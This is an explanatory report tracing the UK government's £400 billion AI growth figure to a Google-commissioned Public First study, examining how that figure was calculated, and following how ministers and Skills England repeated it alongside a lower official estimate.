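# The Google-commissioned report behind the UK government's £400 billion AI growth figure

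## What the £400 billion figure is and how to read it

The £400 billion figure is an estimate of the value that generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) could create for the British economy by 2030. It comes from Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report that Google commissioned. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* included the figure in January 2025, and public bodies repeated it into 2026.

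On 26 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that Google had commissioned the report behind the £400 billion figure. Narayan also gave a newer government estimate that AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy in 2030, with £120 billion as the central case. Both statements were in a written answer to an MP's question, published in UK Parliament's database of written questions as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The press reported the answer in early November, more than a week later.

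### Who was involved

Google commissioned the report and had two interests in the result. It sells AI tools of the kind the estimate covers, and it used the report to ask the government for a national skills service, a research cloud and lighter-touch regulation. Public First, a British policy and research consultancy, calculated the figure and wrote that Google supplied no additional data and endorsed none of the estimates. In the foreword, however, Debbie Weinstein, Google's managing director for the UK and Ireland, presents the £400 billion as "an untapped potential". Public First does similar work for other technology companies, including Microsoft, which commissioned its *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*. The firm appears in that report as an "independent consultancy".

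Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, wrote the Action Plan. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of research, at the time. Peter Kyle, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, told MPs that he had asked Clifford for the plan in July 2024 (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025). Kyle's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), later published the method behind the government's own, lower estimate. Skills England, the government agency for skills and apprenticeships, was among the bodies that repeated the £400 billion figure.

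Narayan has been the Labour MP for Vale of Glamorgan since July 2024. Ben Spencer, Conservative MP for Runnymede and Weybridge since December 2019, asked the question. UK Parliament's *Dr Ben Spencer* lists him as Shadow Minister (Cabinet Office), the opposition's counterpart to ministers in that department. Stan (2026) calls him the shadow AI minister in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, a news story on The Next Web. The two descriptions are consistent because the Cabinet Office had by then taken over much of AI policy.

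### Why DSIT did not answer

By October 2026 there was no DSIT to put the question to. On 20 July, as Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported, Andy Burnham's Downing Street confirmed the end of a stand-alone science department and its merger with the business department. "Merger" is only roughly right. According to the fact sheet in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, dated 22 July, ministers shared DSIT's work out among several departments:

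- The Department for Business and Trade took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).
- The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work from the centre, took AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute.
- The culture department took telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service.

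Narayan had been a junior minister at DSIT since September 2025. On 20 July 2026 he was promoted to Minister of State for AI, jointly in BIST and the Cabinet Office, and he attends Cabinet, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists AI strategy among his Cabinet Office duties, and AI policy and "economy-wide adoption" among his BIST duties. Spencer had asked the business secretary about a claim that AI adoption would enlarge the economy, so the question fell within Narayan's BIST duties.

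The two politicians who had run DSIT while the figure was in use, Kyle and his successor Liz Kendall, left the government in the same reshuffle. Narayan was a backbencher when the Action Plan came out, so he was accounting for a number that other people had chosen.

### The economic terms

The government states its estimate in gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what an economy produces minus the goods and services used up in producing it. Gross domestic product (GDP) is GVA plus taxes on products, such as VAT, minus subsidies on products. In Britain, GDP is roughly a tenth larger than GVA and the two move together, so the choice of measure explains very little of the gap between £400 billion and £120 billion.

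Public First used the word "value", which is looser. Elsewhere in the 2023 report, it estimates benefits that GDP doesn't count. For example, it asked people whether they would give up Google Search for a month in return for a sum of money, and used their answers to estimate what the free service is worth to its users. But for the £400 billion, it gives an equivalent rate of economic growth, which only makes sense if the value is output.

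The remaining terms are easier to explain with an invented country that produces £1,000 billion a year and whose workforce never changes in size or hours. Labour productivity growth is the yearly percentage rise in output per worker or per hour worked. Because this country's workforce is fixed, its output grows exactly as fast as its productivity.

Forecasters expect productivity there to grow by 1% a year. That forecast is the baseline, the path of the economy without the AI effect. AI then adds one percentage point, raising growth to 2% a year. (A one per cent increase in the growth rate would raise it only to 1.01%.) After five years the country produces £1,104 billion a year, compared with £1,051 billion in the baseline.

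In year five, AI adds £53 billion to annual output relative to the baseline. Comparing year five with the starting point gives £104 billion, but that includes growth that would have happened without AI. Adding up the extra output of all five years (£10 billion, then 20, 31, 42 and 53) gives £156 billion. This total is legitimate, but it measures the gain over the whole period rather than in a single year, and it rises with each additional year counted.

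### One year's gain or a running total

Narayan's wording ties the government's estimate to GVA "in 2030", so it is a figure for a single year, like the £53 billion. Public First wrote "by 2030", which could mean either the gain in that year alone or the sum of all the gains up to then.

The reading of £400 billion as a single-year figure is much better supported. Stanton (2025), in *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity*, a post on Public First's own site, put the potential gain at up to £400 billion "in annual economic growth". The wording is clumsy, because growth of £400 billion every year would be far more than anyone has proposed, but "annual" suggests a yearly amount.

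The growth rate in the 2023 report also suggests that the £400 billion is an annual gain reached by 2030, rather than a running total. Public First equated the £400 billion with growth of 2.6% a year. The British economy was then producing roughly £2.5 trillion a year, and £400 billion is 16% of that. To become 16% larger in six or seven years, an economy has to grow by between 2.1% and 2.5% a year, which is close to the published rate. If the £400 billion were a running total of gains that rose evenly over the seven years to 2030, the gain in the last year would be only £100 billion, or 4% of the economy, and the matching growth rate would be about 0.6% a year.

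In the same pages, Public First also calculated that the economy would have been over 16% larger if growth in the previous fifteen years had matched that of the fifteen before. Sixteen per cent is again about £400 billion, and the report describes the AI gain as enough to end the "recent growth stagnation". This suggests that both estimates very probably measure extra output in one year, so the gap between them probably does not come from comparing a cumulative total with a single year's figure.

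Public First credits £400 billion to AI but gives no baseline forecast to compare it with. Growth of 2.6% a year from £2.5 trillion would add about £415 billion in six years, but the report's phrase "equivalent to" leaves it unclear whether the 2.6% is AI's contribution alone or total growth. If it is AI's contribution alone, ordinary growth comes on top, and with ordinary growth of 1% the whole economy would have to grow by about 3.6% a year. If it is total growth, part of the £400 billion would have come without AI, as with the invented country's £104 billion.

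### A potential, with conditions

The £400 billion figure is an estimate of what could happen, not a forecast of what will. Google's *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), which announced the report, qualified the figure with the words "under the right conditions". Two years later, Stanton said that half of the £400 billion depended on getting the workforce to use AI at all. The estimate is also closer to a gross benefit than a net one. Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023), a business news report from the week of publication, pointed out that the estimate doesn't account for the impact on some jobs and businesses.

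Two estimates of Google's economic impact are easy to confuse with the government's estimate of what AI might add in 2030, which has a central case of £120 billion and a top of £140 billion. In 2023 Public First also estimated that Google's existing products, such as Search, Maps and Android, would support £118 billion of economic activity that year. Public First's later report, *Google's Economic Impact in the UK*, raised this to £140 billion for 2025. Both figures describe Google's existing business and are unrelated to the government's estimate.

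The £200 billion figure also has two different meanings. In the 2023 report it is extra revenue for public services, while in the title of Stanton's post it is the half of the £400 billion that depends on wider use.

### Chronology

- **July 2023:** Google publishes Public First's report, with the estimate of over £400 billion by 2030.
- **July 2024:** Peter Kyle commissions Matt Clifford to write a plan for AI.
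- **13 January 2025:** The government publishes the Action Plan, which includes the £400 billion.
- **25 April 2025:** Public First describes the £400 billion as an annual gain, in a post on new research with Google.
- **20 July 2026:** Downing Street confirms the end of DSIT, and Narayan becomes Minister of State for AI.
- **9 October 2026:** Ben Spencer tables a question about the evidence for the figure.
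- **26 October 2026:** Narayan names the Google-commissioned report as the source and gives the range of £55 billion to £140 billion.
- **6 November 2026:** The Next Web publishes its story, one of several in the press that month.

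## How Public First calculated the figure for Google

Public First devoted most of *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* to the value of Google's existing products. The main text covers the £400 billion figure in two sentences, and the report explains the method only in six bullet points in an appendix. In the answer that UK Parliament published in October 2026, Narayan described the underlying analysis as already publicly available.

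### A report about Google's products

Google had not published an economic impact report on Britain for three years (Williams, 2023, *AI tech shift is ‘most profound’ seen in our lifetimes*). The first part of the report contains the £118 billion estimate for Google's existing products.

For advertising, for example, Public First estimated what British businesses spend on Google's search adverts and multiplied it by eight. It assumed that a business earns £2 for every £1 it spends on adverts, that it gets five free clicks from search results for every click on an advert, and that a free click is worth 70% as much as a paid one. Each £1 spent then brings in £2 from adverts and £7 from free clicks, or £8 after subtracting the £1 cost. The £2 comes from a 2009 paper by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, and the 70% is Google's own estimate.

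Public First disclosed that Google supplied no "additional" data, which still allowed it to use estimates that Google had already published, such as the 70%. Google also asked for chapters on three uses of AI: making work accessible to disabled people, improving cyber security and limiting climate change.

Public First also polled over 4,000 members of the public and 1,000 senior business leaders, and it offers the full tables for download. The tables don't help anyone check the £400 billion, because the polls don't appear in any of the six points about that figure.

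Google's policy requests come straight after the £400 billion:

- a National Skills Service, which would assess people's skills, recommend training and accredit it with points, on the model of the university admissions service UCAS
- a target for public spending on research and development to stay above the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by 2030
- Innovation Impact Assessments, which would check new policies for their effect on innovation, possibly with a panel of business leaders and academics
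- a UK Research Cloud, which would give researchers shared computing power and access to government datasets

The £400 billion was part of the case for at least one policy that could bring business to Google, the research cloud. The report describes it as a partnership that would include technology companies, and Google sells cloud computing.

### From job tasks to the whole economy

Public First started with O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a US government database that breaks jobs down into tasks, and used about 17,000 tasks from some 800 occupations. The example below illustrates the method using an invented occupation, lettings administrator, and made-up numbers.

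| Task | Weight in the job | Likelihood that AI could halve the time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing letters and adverts | 25% | 90% |
| Keeping tenancy records | 20% | 60% |
| Showing flats | 35% | 0% |
| Settling disputes | 20% | 10% |

Public First used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to estimate how likely AI was to cut the time each task takes by at least half. The last column shows these likelihoods.

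The weights come from O*NET's ratings of how important, frequent and relevant each task is to the occupation, not from the hours spent on it. Settling a dispute, for example, may be an administrator's most important task in a month but take only an afternoon, so the weights can misstate how much working time AI would save.

Public First used the likelihoods and the weights to work out the share of each occupation that AI could "automate". The word is a bit strong, since a task that takes half as long still needs a person for the remaining time. It's unclear how Public First counted uncertain scores. The administrator's share is 45%, from letters and records, if every task with a likelihood above 50% counts in full, but only 36.5% if each task counts in proportion to its likelihood.

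Public First then combined the occupations into broader groups, weighting each occupation by its share of US employment and its average wage bill, so that common and well-paid jobs counted for more. For example, if lettings administrators earned 1% of all American wages, their 45% would add 0.45 percentage points to the share for the whole economy.

Public First applied the US scores to Britain by matching each US occupation to the corresponding British one. A British administrator gets the American administrator's score, even if their tasks differ. For example, English landlords have to put tenants' deposits in a protection scheme, which creates paperwork that an American task list may not include.

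Sixth, Public First assumed that generative AI would take 10 to 20 years to have its full effect, based on earlier general-purpose technologies (ones that change most industries), such as the steam engine or the personal computer.

Scores like these measure where AI could save time, which researchers call exposure. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative survey of American workers and found that exposure scores explain only some of workers' actual use of AI.

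In April 2026 Google matched a sample of nearly 15 million interactions with its AI products to O*NET's tasks. According to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*, the occupations with some recorded use covered 88% of US employment, but the median one passed Google's threshold on only 21% of its tasks. The sample excludes rival products, so it understates overall AI use. Still, a high exposure score evidently doesn't by itself lead to use, even after three years.

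### Checking the headline numbers

Growth of 2.6% a year closely matches the £400 billion figure over six years, but not over the seven from 2023 to 2030. Seven years of growth at that rate would make the economy 19.7% larger (1.026 to the power of seven is 1.197). On a GDP of about £2.5 trillion, the increase would be £492 billion, almost a quarter more than £400 billion.

The £200 billion of extra revenue for public services is harder to accept, because it is half of the gain. In 2023 taxes were about 36% of British GDP, and total government receipts were about 40%. At those rates, £400 billion of extra output would yield £144 billion to £160 billion. The state takes a larger share of extra income than of existing income, because people move into higher tax bands, but a share of half would be surprising.

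Public First had used a lower share just before. It wrote that the 16% of output lost to slow growth, also about £400 billion, would have meant "over an additional £150 billion for public services". In the next passage, it valued a gain of the same size at £200 billion to the state.

Most of these numbers fit if 2.6% is the annual growth rate of the whole economy over seven years. Annual output in 2030 would then be £492 billion higher, with £400 billion of that from AI and £92 billion from ordinary growth of about 0.5% a year. That baseline is bleak, but Public First did write of "growth stagnation". Government receipts at 40% of the full £492 billion would be £197 billion, very close to the published £200 billion. If Public First did work this way, some of the £200 billion comes from growth unrelated to AI. This is a guess, since the report doesn't show the calculation.

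The estimate of time saved fits the £400 billion figure least well. Public First calculated that generative AI could save the average British worker over 100 hours a year, and 100 hours is about 6% of the roughly 1,600 hours they work. If workers spent those 100 hours producing at the same rate as in the rest of their working time, output would rise by 6.7%, or about £167 billion. A gain of £400 billion would require saving more than 220 hours per worker.

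Stanton wrote in 2025 that workers who had taken a short AI course reported saving 122 hours, 22% more than the modelled estimate. The modelled estimate was therefore 100 hours, so "over 100" does not mean a much higher figure such as 220. AI can also add value without saving time, for example through new products, but the six points include no method for counting such gains.

Two other reports that Public First wrote for Google, both from September 2023, also suggest a smaller number. *Google's Impact in the EU 2023* estimates the gain from generative AI at €1.2 trillion, or 8% of GDP. *Google's Economic Impact in Canada* estimates it at 210 billion Canadian dollars, or 8% of GVA, and the time saved is again over 100 hours per worker. The same share of the British economy would be £200 billion.

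For the EU and Canada, Public First used a coarser O*NET list of 51 types of work activity instead of scoring 17,000 tasks, and it relied on the bank Goldman Sachs to identify which activities AI could automate. AI is unlikely to do twice as much for Britain as for Canada, so most of the difference between their estimates probably comes from the method. Public First nevertheless listed the British result in the EU report as an additional £400 billion "in GDP", alongside Goldman Sachs's own estimate of a 7% increase in global GDP over ten years.

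### What the method note leaves out

The six points end with a share of tasks and a timescale, but none of them converts these into pounds. Public First must have made several more assumptions to do that, and a hypothetical economy shows how much those assumptions matter.

In this example, the economy produces £2.5 trillion a year, and AI halves the time needed for 30% of the work. Every business uses AI fully, and workers spend all the hours they save on equally productive work. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 85, so output rises by 17.6%, or £441 billion. Each row of the table changes one of these assumptions and keeps the others.

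| Changed assumption | Extra output per year |
|---|---|
| None | £441 billion |
| AI can help with 20% of the work, not 30% | £278 billion |
| Businesses don't invest in more equipment and premises | £256 billion |
| Half of the saved hours go unused | £221 billion |
| AI cuts the time by a fifth, not a half | £160 billion |
| AI has had only 29% of its full effect | £126 billion |

Public First asked whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes, but it's not clear what time saving it then assumed for the tasks that met this test. Early experiments often found savings of much less than half. In one experiment that Public First cites in the 2023 report, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more cases an hour, so each case took about 12% less time. Public First's later report for Microsoft put the typical productivity improvement in early studies at 20% to 30%.

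Workers who get more done usually need more equipment, software and space. In the EU and Canadian reports, Public First assumed that "capital intensity remains constant", which means that investment keeps pace. It made the same assumption in its *Korea Economic Opportunity Report 2026 Methodology Note* (2026), also written for Google. For Microsoft, it accounted for labour's share of national income, which can lower the result because AI saves labour but not capital. The table assumes a labour share of 60%. The 2023 British note mentions neither constant capital intensity nor the labour share.

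New technologies tend to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. Public First assumed that AI would take 10 to 20 years to have its full effect, but did not give a starting year, the shape of the curve or how far along it 2030 would be.

The choice makes a large difference. If an S-curve starts in 2022 at 1% of the full effect and takes ten years to reach 99%, AI has had 94% of its effect by 2030. If it takes twenty years, AI has had 29%. A gain of £400 billion in 2030 would imply an eventual gain of about £425 billion in the ten-year case, but £1.4 trillion in the twenty-year case, which is more than half of the British economy.

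For Microsoft, Public First used an S-curve of around 20 years from 2022, the slow end of its range. It estimated a gain of £550 billion by 2035 and calculated that a roll-out five years longer would reduce this by over £150 billion. The S-curve described above gives a reduction of £174 billion, so it is probably similar to Public First's. It also gives a gain of about £196 billion in 2030, so Public First's assumptions for Microsoft seem to produce about half the figure it gave Google for that year.

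Adoption may be faster than that. In its 2026 report for Google, Public First found that the share of the British workforce using AI had risen from 34% to 73% in a year. But the 73% includes people who use AI at work once a month, and Public First classed only 15% of adults as advanced users.

Public First didn't name the language model that scored the tasks, and it didn't report its instructions to the model or any check of the scores against human judgement. In its work for Microsoft, it named OpenAI's GPT-4 and explained that the question covered both such a model and tools built on it. That wording should raise the scores, because specialised software can do things that a chatbot alone can't. The 2023 note uses only the term "AI", which could mean the AI of 2023 or that of 2030.

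Using a different model or question could plausibly move the exposed share by ten percentage points, which is worth over £160 billion in the invented economy. The estimate could be too high or too low. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, and a cautious model may have ruled out tasks that AI can now do.

Public First gave only one figure, "over £400 billion", without a low or a high case. A range would have been more informative, given how many assumptions were open. Its EU report two months later did list some unknowns, such as how fast AI would improve and how long businesses would need to adapt. By April 2025 Stanton was writing "up to £400 billion", which made the figure a maximum instead of a minimum.

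Public First's estimates for the public sector give some idea of how wide a range might be. Chatterjee (2024), in *Generative AI could save UK's public sector up to £38 billion*, presented research for Google Cloud that estimated savings of up to £38 billion a year by 2030. The Microsoft report estimates just over £12 billion by the same year. A threefold difference is large for estimates from one firm, though the two may not cover the same jobs or kinds of saving.

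An hour that AI saves adds to output only if someone uses it to produce something else. The method doesn't allow for people who lose their jobs and don't find equally productive ones. Google's Debbie Weinstein acknowledged at the time that "there will be some jobs that will be lost", as Williams reported, and expected new ones to appear.

Employers told Public First much the same. Among businesses planning to invest in AI-based automation, 79% in the EU and 61% in Canada said they would probably move the freed time to more valuable tasks. Those are only intentions, and early British evidence is less encouraging. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimates that job postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% below the level expected from hiring patterns before ChatGPT. It interprets this as an early sign that displacement may already outweigh the productivity gains. Other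 factors, including higher interest rates, held back hiring in those years, so AI may not account for the full 5.5%.

### "Under the right conditions"

When Google announced the report, it attached conditions to the £400 billion but didn't list them. The closest thing to a list is Google's policy requests, which the report presents as the way for Britain to take full advantage of AI. But none of the six points depends on a skills service or a research cloud, so the estimate can't show how much of the £400 billion Britain would lose without them. A calculation like the one for a five-year delay in the Microsoft report would have made the conditions more concrete.

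The qualification also soon disappeared. The report's executive summary gives the figure without it. Computer Weekly's *Google research highlights UK economic benefits of widespread AI adoption* quotes Weinstein on "a potential £400bn AI-powered economic boost" and reports that Paul Scully, then the minister for tech and the digital economy, welcomed Google's findings on the day they came out.

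## How the figure entered government and was repeated

In September 2024, fourteen months after Public First's report came out, Google presented the £400 billion figure to the new government in a policy paper, *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*. Labour had taken office that July, and Matt Clifford was already working on the Action Plan. Google credited the estimate to its 2023 report with Public First and repeated the equivalent growth rate of 2.6% a year. The policy paper has the same title as the separate report that Public First wrote for Microsoft.

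Debbie Weinstein wrote in the foreword that the benefits "will not come automatically", and the rest of the paper sets out what Google wanted. Google repeated its 2023 requests for a skills service and a research cloud. It also fitted its requests to Labour's plans, proposing to link the cloud to the National Data Library, Labour's planned collection of public datasets. It asked for better conditions for data centres and a more flexible apprenticeship levy, a tax on large employers that pays for training.

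Some of this resembles what Clifford recommended. He proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get power and planning permission faster, and he praised Britain's "pro-innovation" regulation. But he didn't propose a National Skills Service, and he wanted public computing to use several hardware suppliers so that the government wouldn't be locked in to one. Other technology companies also wanted data centres and light regulation, so the overlap is weak evidence of Google's influence on the plan.

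### One sentence and its footnote

The UK government published Clifford's plan on 13 January 2025. He wrote that AI adoption could grow the economy by "an additional £400 billion by 2030" by improving innovation and productivity at work. The sentence introduces three recommendations, at the end of the second of the plan's three parts, for getting private businesses to use AI: working through the Industrial Strategy, appointing a champion for each key industry, and supporting adoption in every region. None of these depends on the size of the figure, since a gain of £100 billion would justify them equally well.

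Footnote 19 of the plan cites Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* but dates it to 2024, a year late. A reader could gather from the title that the report was about Google, but nothing in the footnote indicates that Google commissioned it.

The footnote also has an access date, 15 October 2024, only weeks after Google's policy paper. Seven of the plan's footnotes have the same date, including one on American school cyber security competitions and one on NHS diagnostics, so most likely somebody checked a batch of references that day. The date doesn't show when Clifford or his team first came across the figure, or who pointed them to it.

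The £400 billion figure was better documented than some of the plan's other claims, since anyone could look up the report it came from. Clifford also wrote that AI assistants can free up to 20% of an employee's time and that AI can cut the time needed to produce some documents by 20% to 80%. The plan's source for both claims is "Business leader interviews, August 2024", and it doesn't name the interviewees.

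It's less clear whose claim it was. The government's website classes the plan as an independent report, but Peter Kyle, as secretary of state, presented it to Parliament. Hansard (2025), the official record of debates, shows that when Alan Mak, Kyle's Conservative opposite number, mocked the plan's jargon, Kyle replied, "It was not Labour's report but Matt Clifford's report." He said he had looked at the recommendations, seen the logic in them and agreed.

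The prime minister, Keir Starmer, endorsed the plan in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025). The response agrees to all three recommendations on private-sector adoption but doesn't repeat the £400 billion figure. So in January 2025 ministers had clearly adopted Clifford's policies, but it's doubtful whether they had also accepted his figure.

Mak's reply to Kyle for the opposition dealt with funding, delays and energy supply, but did not question the £400 billion figure. Almost 21 months passed before Ben Spencer asked what the evidence for it was.

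### The other number on launch day

The government's press office used a different estimate for the launch. According to its press release of 13 January, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if the UK fully embraces it. The press office valued this gain at "up to an average £47 billion" a year over a decade.

The £47 billion and £400 billion figures probably measure different things. On an economy of £2.5 trillion, an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth is worth £37.5 billion in the first year. If growth is higher by the same amount in the second year, the economy is about £76 billion larger than it would have been, so the average gain over ten years would be far more than £47 billion.

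The £47 billion makes much more sense as the amount by which the annual gain grows each year. It is 1.5% of £3.1 trillion, a plausible average size for the British economy over the following decade. The gain would then reach about £190 billion a year after five years and £400 billion after ten, both measured against an economy of £2.5 trillion. The IMF-based estimate would be roughly half of Clifford's figure in 2030 and would reach it around 2035. This is a reconstruction, because the release doesn't explain the calculation. The estimate is also still an upper limit, since "as much as" and "up to" both appear in the original.

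News coverage that day did not make this clear. Fortune (2025) reported that AI could be worth £47 billion to the UK each year over a decade, leaving out the "up to". Kyle's opening statement to MPs contains neither number. He talked about investment instead, including £14 billion that companies had promised that week.

The Treasury was still using the IMF's estimate six months later. In late June 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of AI's effect on growth. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, answered on 8 July with the IMF's figure of 1.5 percentage points, as UK Parliament's *Business* (2025) records.

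### Google brings the figure back

In April 2025 Google and Public First published *AI Works*, a report on how to get more people to use AI at work. In his post about the report, Stanton wrote that half of the £400 billion depended on the workforce. Only 34% of workers then used generative AI, and 44% of those used it daily, or about 15% of all workers.

Google and Public First gave teachers, trade union members and employees of small businesses a few hours of practical training. Daily use tripled among the union members and doubled in the other two groups. Among women over 55 it rose from 9% to 29%. These are large effects for so little training, and they support the claim that a lack of training is all that keeps many people from using AI. They are weaker support for the £200 billion figure, which depends on how much more people produce once they use AI. The only evidence in the post on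 that point is the participants' own reports of the time they saved.

Two months later the figure appeared on a government page again, this time in a quotation. Kyle had met technology companies on 13 June to discuss training 7.5 million workers, and the UK government's *Tech giants join government to kick off plans* quotes the firms. Weinstein, by then Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, cited *AI Works* and looked forward to unlocking "a £400 billion economic boost", without giving a date or qualifying the figure with "could".

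In his own comment in the release, Kyle used a different statistic, the 10 million workers he expected to use AI in their jobs by 2035. He did not mention the £400 billion figure in his January statement either. A company's comment in a press release isn't a government estimate, but a reader who finds it on a government website may mistake it for one.

### Skills England's "£400bn AI skills gap"

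Skills England did more than any other public body to keep the figure going. On 29 October 2025 it published a report on AI skills, with a UK government press release headlined *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*. The headline misdescribes the £400 billion, which the text below it gives as the most that AI adoption might add to the economy by 2030. Adoption depends partly on skills, but businesses also need software, equipment and a reason to change how they work. Google and Public First had tied only half of the sum to the workforce.

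The report gives no monetary value for the gap. Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London, wrote it using six workshops, a roundtable and published research, and cautioned that the workshops were not designed to be statistically representative. The report describes what ten sectors lack. Construction firms, for example, could use drones to survey land, but many of their staff lack basic digital skills. In the creative industries, freelancers are using AI without any training. Employers, especially small ones, often don't know what "AI skills" means.

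Clifford had asked the government to measure the AI skills gap, meaning how many more AI specialists were needed, because existing estimates were "imprecise and outdated". The government agreed and gave Skills England a leading part in the work. Nine months later, the agency's headline instead used Clifford's own £400 billion figure under a new name. Google was more careful this time. In the same release, its director of public policy, Katie O'Donovan, spoke of "a productivity boost worth billions".

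The press release cites only the Action Plan, but the report's introduction, published in Skills England's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), also cites "Google's Impact in the UK 2023 - Public First". The current version of that page is dated 4 November, six days after the press release. Anyone who opened it could find the original report, so it would be unfair to accuse Skills England of hiding the source.

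Both documents give the figure as "up to £400 billion", a more modest claim than in the sources they cite. Clifford wrote "an additional £400 billion", and Public First's 2023 report has "over £400 billion". Skills England may have taken the phrase from Stanton's post, which did present the figure as a maximum, or from *AI Works*, or an editor may have added it as a precaution.

On 28 January 2026, the agency's chair wrote in a blog post, *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026), that a lack of digital and AI skills was holding the country back from AI's "potential to add £400 billion". He left out "up to" and gave no source.

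Skills England last used the figure on 17 March 2026, when it launched an apprenticeship for people who help businesses automate their work. The UK government's press release, *AI apprenticeship to close digital skills gap holding back millions of workers*, contains the figure twice. The version at the top follows Smith's blog almost word for word, and the one in the main text is the "up to" sentence from October without the reference to the Action Plan. Apparently someone assembled the release from older texts and didn't notice that only one of them gave £400 billion as a maximum.

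The release is also inconsistent about when jobs that directly involve AI are expected to reach 3.9 million. The summary gives 2030, but the main text gives 2035. The release quotes Kanishka Narayan only on the need for skills. He had to account for the £400 billion figure seven months later.

### How the wording changed

| Date | Where | What the £400 billion was | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
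| July 2023 | Public First's report for Google | Potential value from generative AI, "over" £400 billion | Its own calculation |
| September 2024 | Google's policy paper | "Over £400 billion in economic value" from AI-powered innovation | Public First's 2023 report |
| 13 January 2025 | UK government, Action Plan | "An additional £400 billion" of growth from AI adoption | The 2023 report, in a footnote |
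| 25 April 2025 | Stanton's post | "Up to £400 billion in annual economic growth", half of it dependent on the workforce | *AI Works* |
| 14 June 2025 | UK government release, quoting Google | "A £400 billion economic boost" | *AI Works* |
| 29 October 2025 | UK government release, headline | A "£400bn AI skills gap" | The Action Plan, in the text |
| Autumn 2025 | Skills England's report | A boost of "up to £400 billion" from AI adoption | The Action Plan and the 2023 report |
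| 28 January 2026 | Smith's blog post | AI's "potential to add £400 billion" | None |
| 17 March 2026 | UK government release on apprenticeships | "Potential to add £400 billion", and later "up to £400 billion" | None |

The first change was to the technology the figure covered. Public First's estimate was for generative AI only, but Google's paper and the Action Plan refer to AI in general, which includes fraud detection and software that reads medical scans. Businesses and hospitals may gain a lot from those uses, but Public First hadn't set out to measure them.

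Clifford's word "additional" changed the meaning more. It excludes growth that would have happened without AI, which the 2023 report doesn't clearly do. But Public First had already used the same word in its report on the EU.

"AI adoption" is also vague. It could mean that most firms have bought a chatbot subscription or that they have reorganised their work around AI, and the gains would be very different. Neither Clifford nor Skills England specified how much adoption the £400 billion required.

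The figure became harder to trace over time. The Action Plan cited the 2023 report in a footnote. Readers of the October release had to find the Action Plan first, and the blog post and the apprenticeship release gave no source. None of these government documents disclosed that Google had commissioned the estimate. Narayan disclosed it in October 2026 in an answer on the UK Parliament website, which also returned to the original claim that generative AI tools could create over £400 billion in value.

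### Two estimates in use at once

The government was already giving its lower range while Skills England was repeating the higher figure. On 17 November 2025, nineteen days after the "skills gap" headline, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said in a written answer to the House of Lords for DSIT that AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to GVA in 2030. She attributed the underlying productivity estimate to the OECD (UK Parliament). The question was about the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for trying out AI products that current rules obstruct, so it wasn't an obvious place to look for a new estimate of AI's value to the whole economy.

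On 28 January 2026, DSIT issued a press release about the expansion of AI Skills Boost, its programme of free online courses. *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* put the possible gain from AI adoption at "up to £140 billion in annual economic output". Smith's blog post about the same programme, published that day, gave the £400 billion figure.

The two bodies knew something of each other's work. Skills England had set the standard that the courses had to meet, and DSIT's release quotes Smith, but nobody seems to have compared the texts.

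DSIT's release contains both figures. In the notes at the end, Maureen Costello of Google Cloud describes training as key to a productivity boost "worth over £400 billion in growth by 2030". Sue Duke of LinkedIn mentions gains of more than £400 billion in "productive capacity". She gives no source, and the different phrase may mean that her number comes from another study. The £400 billion figure is almost three times the government's own, and the release gives no explanation for the difference.

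The £140 billion figure was no easier to check. The release has three source notes, including one for a comparison with the Open University, but none for the economic estimate. The release says "up to" £140 billion, which is accurate, but it omits the bottom of the range, £55 billion.

The government's progress report on the Action Plan, published a day later, contains neither figure. The report is mostly a list of things done, so the omission doesn't show that DSIT had lost confidence in the £400 billion figure.

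The government again gave different figures on 17 March. Skills England's press release announcing its apprenticeship cited the £400 billion figure twice, while Lloyd gave the Lords a range of £55 billion to £140 billion in answer to a question about productivity (UK Parliament). DSIT had by then been using the lower estimate for four months.

The magazine WIRED later reported on this overlap. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Government's £400 Billion AI Boost Figure Came From a Google-Commissioned Report* (2026), a summary of the WIRED report, ministers had the lower estimate from at least November 2025, which matches Lloyd's first answer. The summary also puts official use of the higher figure at nearly two years, spanning two governments.

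That is harder to match to the documents. The Action Plan and the apprenticeship release are fourteen months apart. The period reaches 21 months, and includes Andy Burnham's government as well as Starmer's, only if it runs up to Narayan's answer. For the last seven of those months, the clearest evidence of "use" is that the older pages were still online.

The wording around the lower range also changed. In November Lloyd wrote that AI could add the money "in 2030", meaning that single year. In March, and again in an answer of 28 April (UK Parliament), this became "by 2030", the same ambiguous phrase Public First had used. "AI adoption" also became "widespread AI adoption". Narayan's answer in October went back to "in 2030".

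## How the government calculated its own estimate

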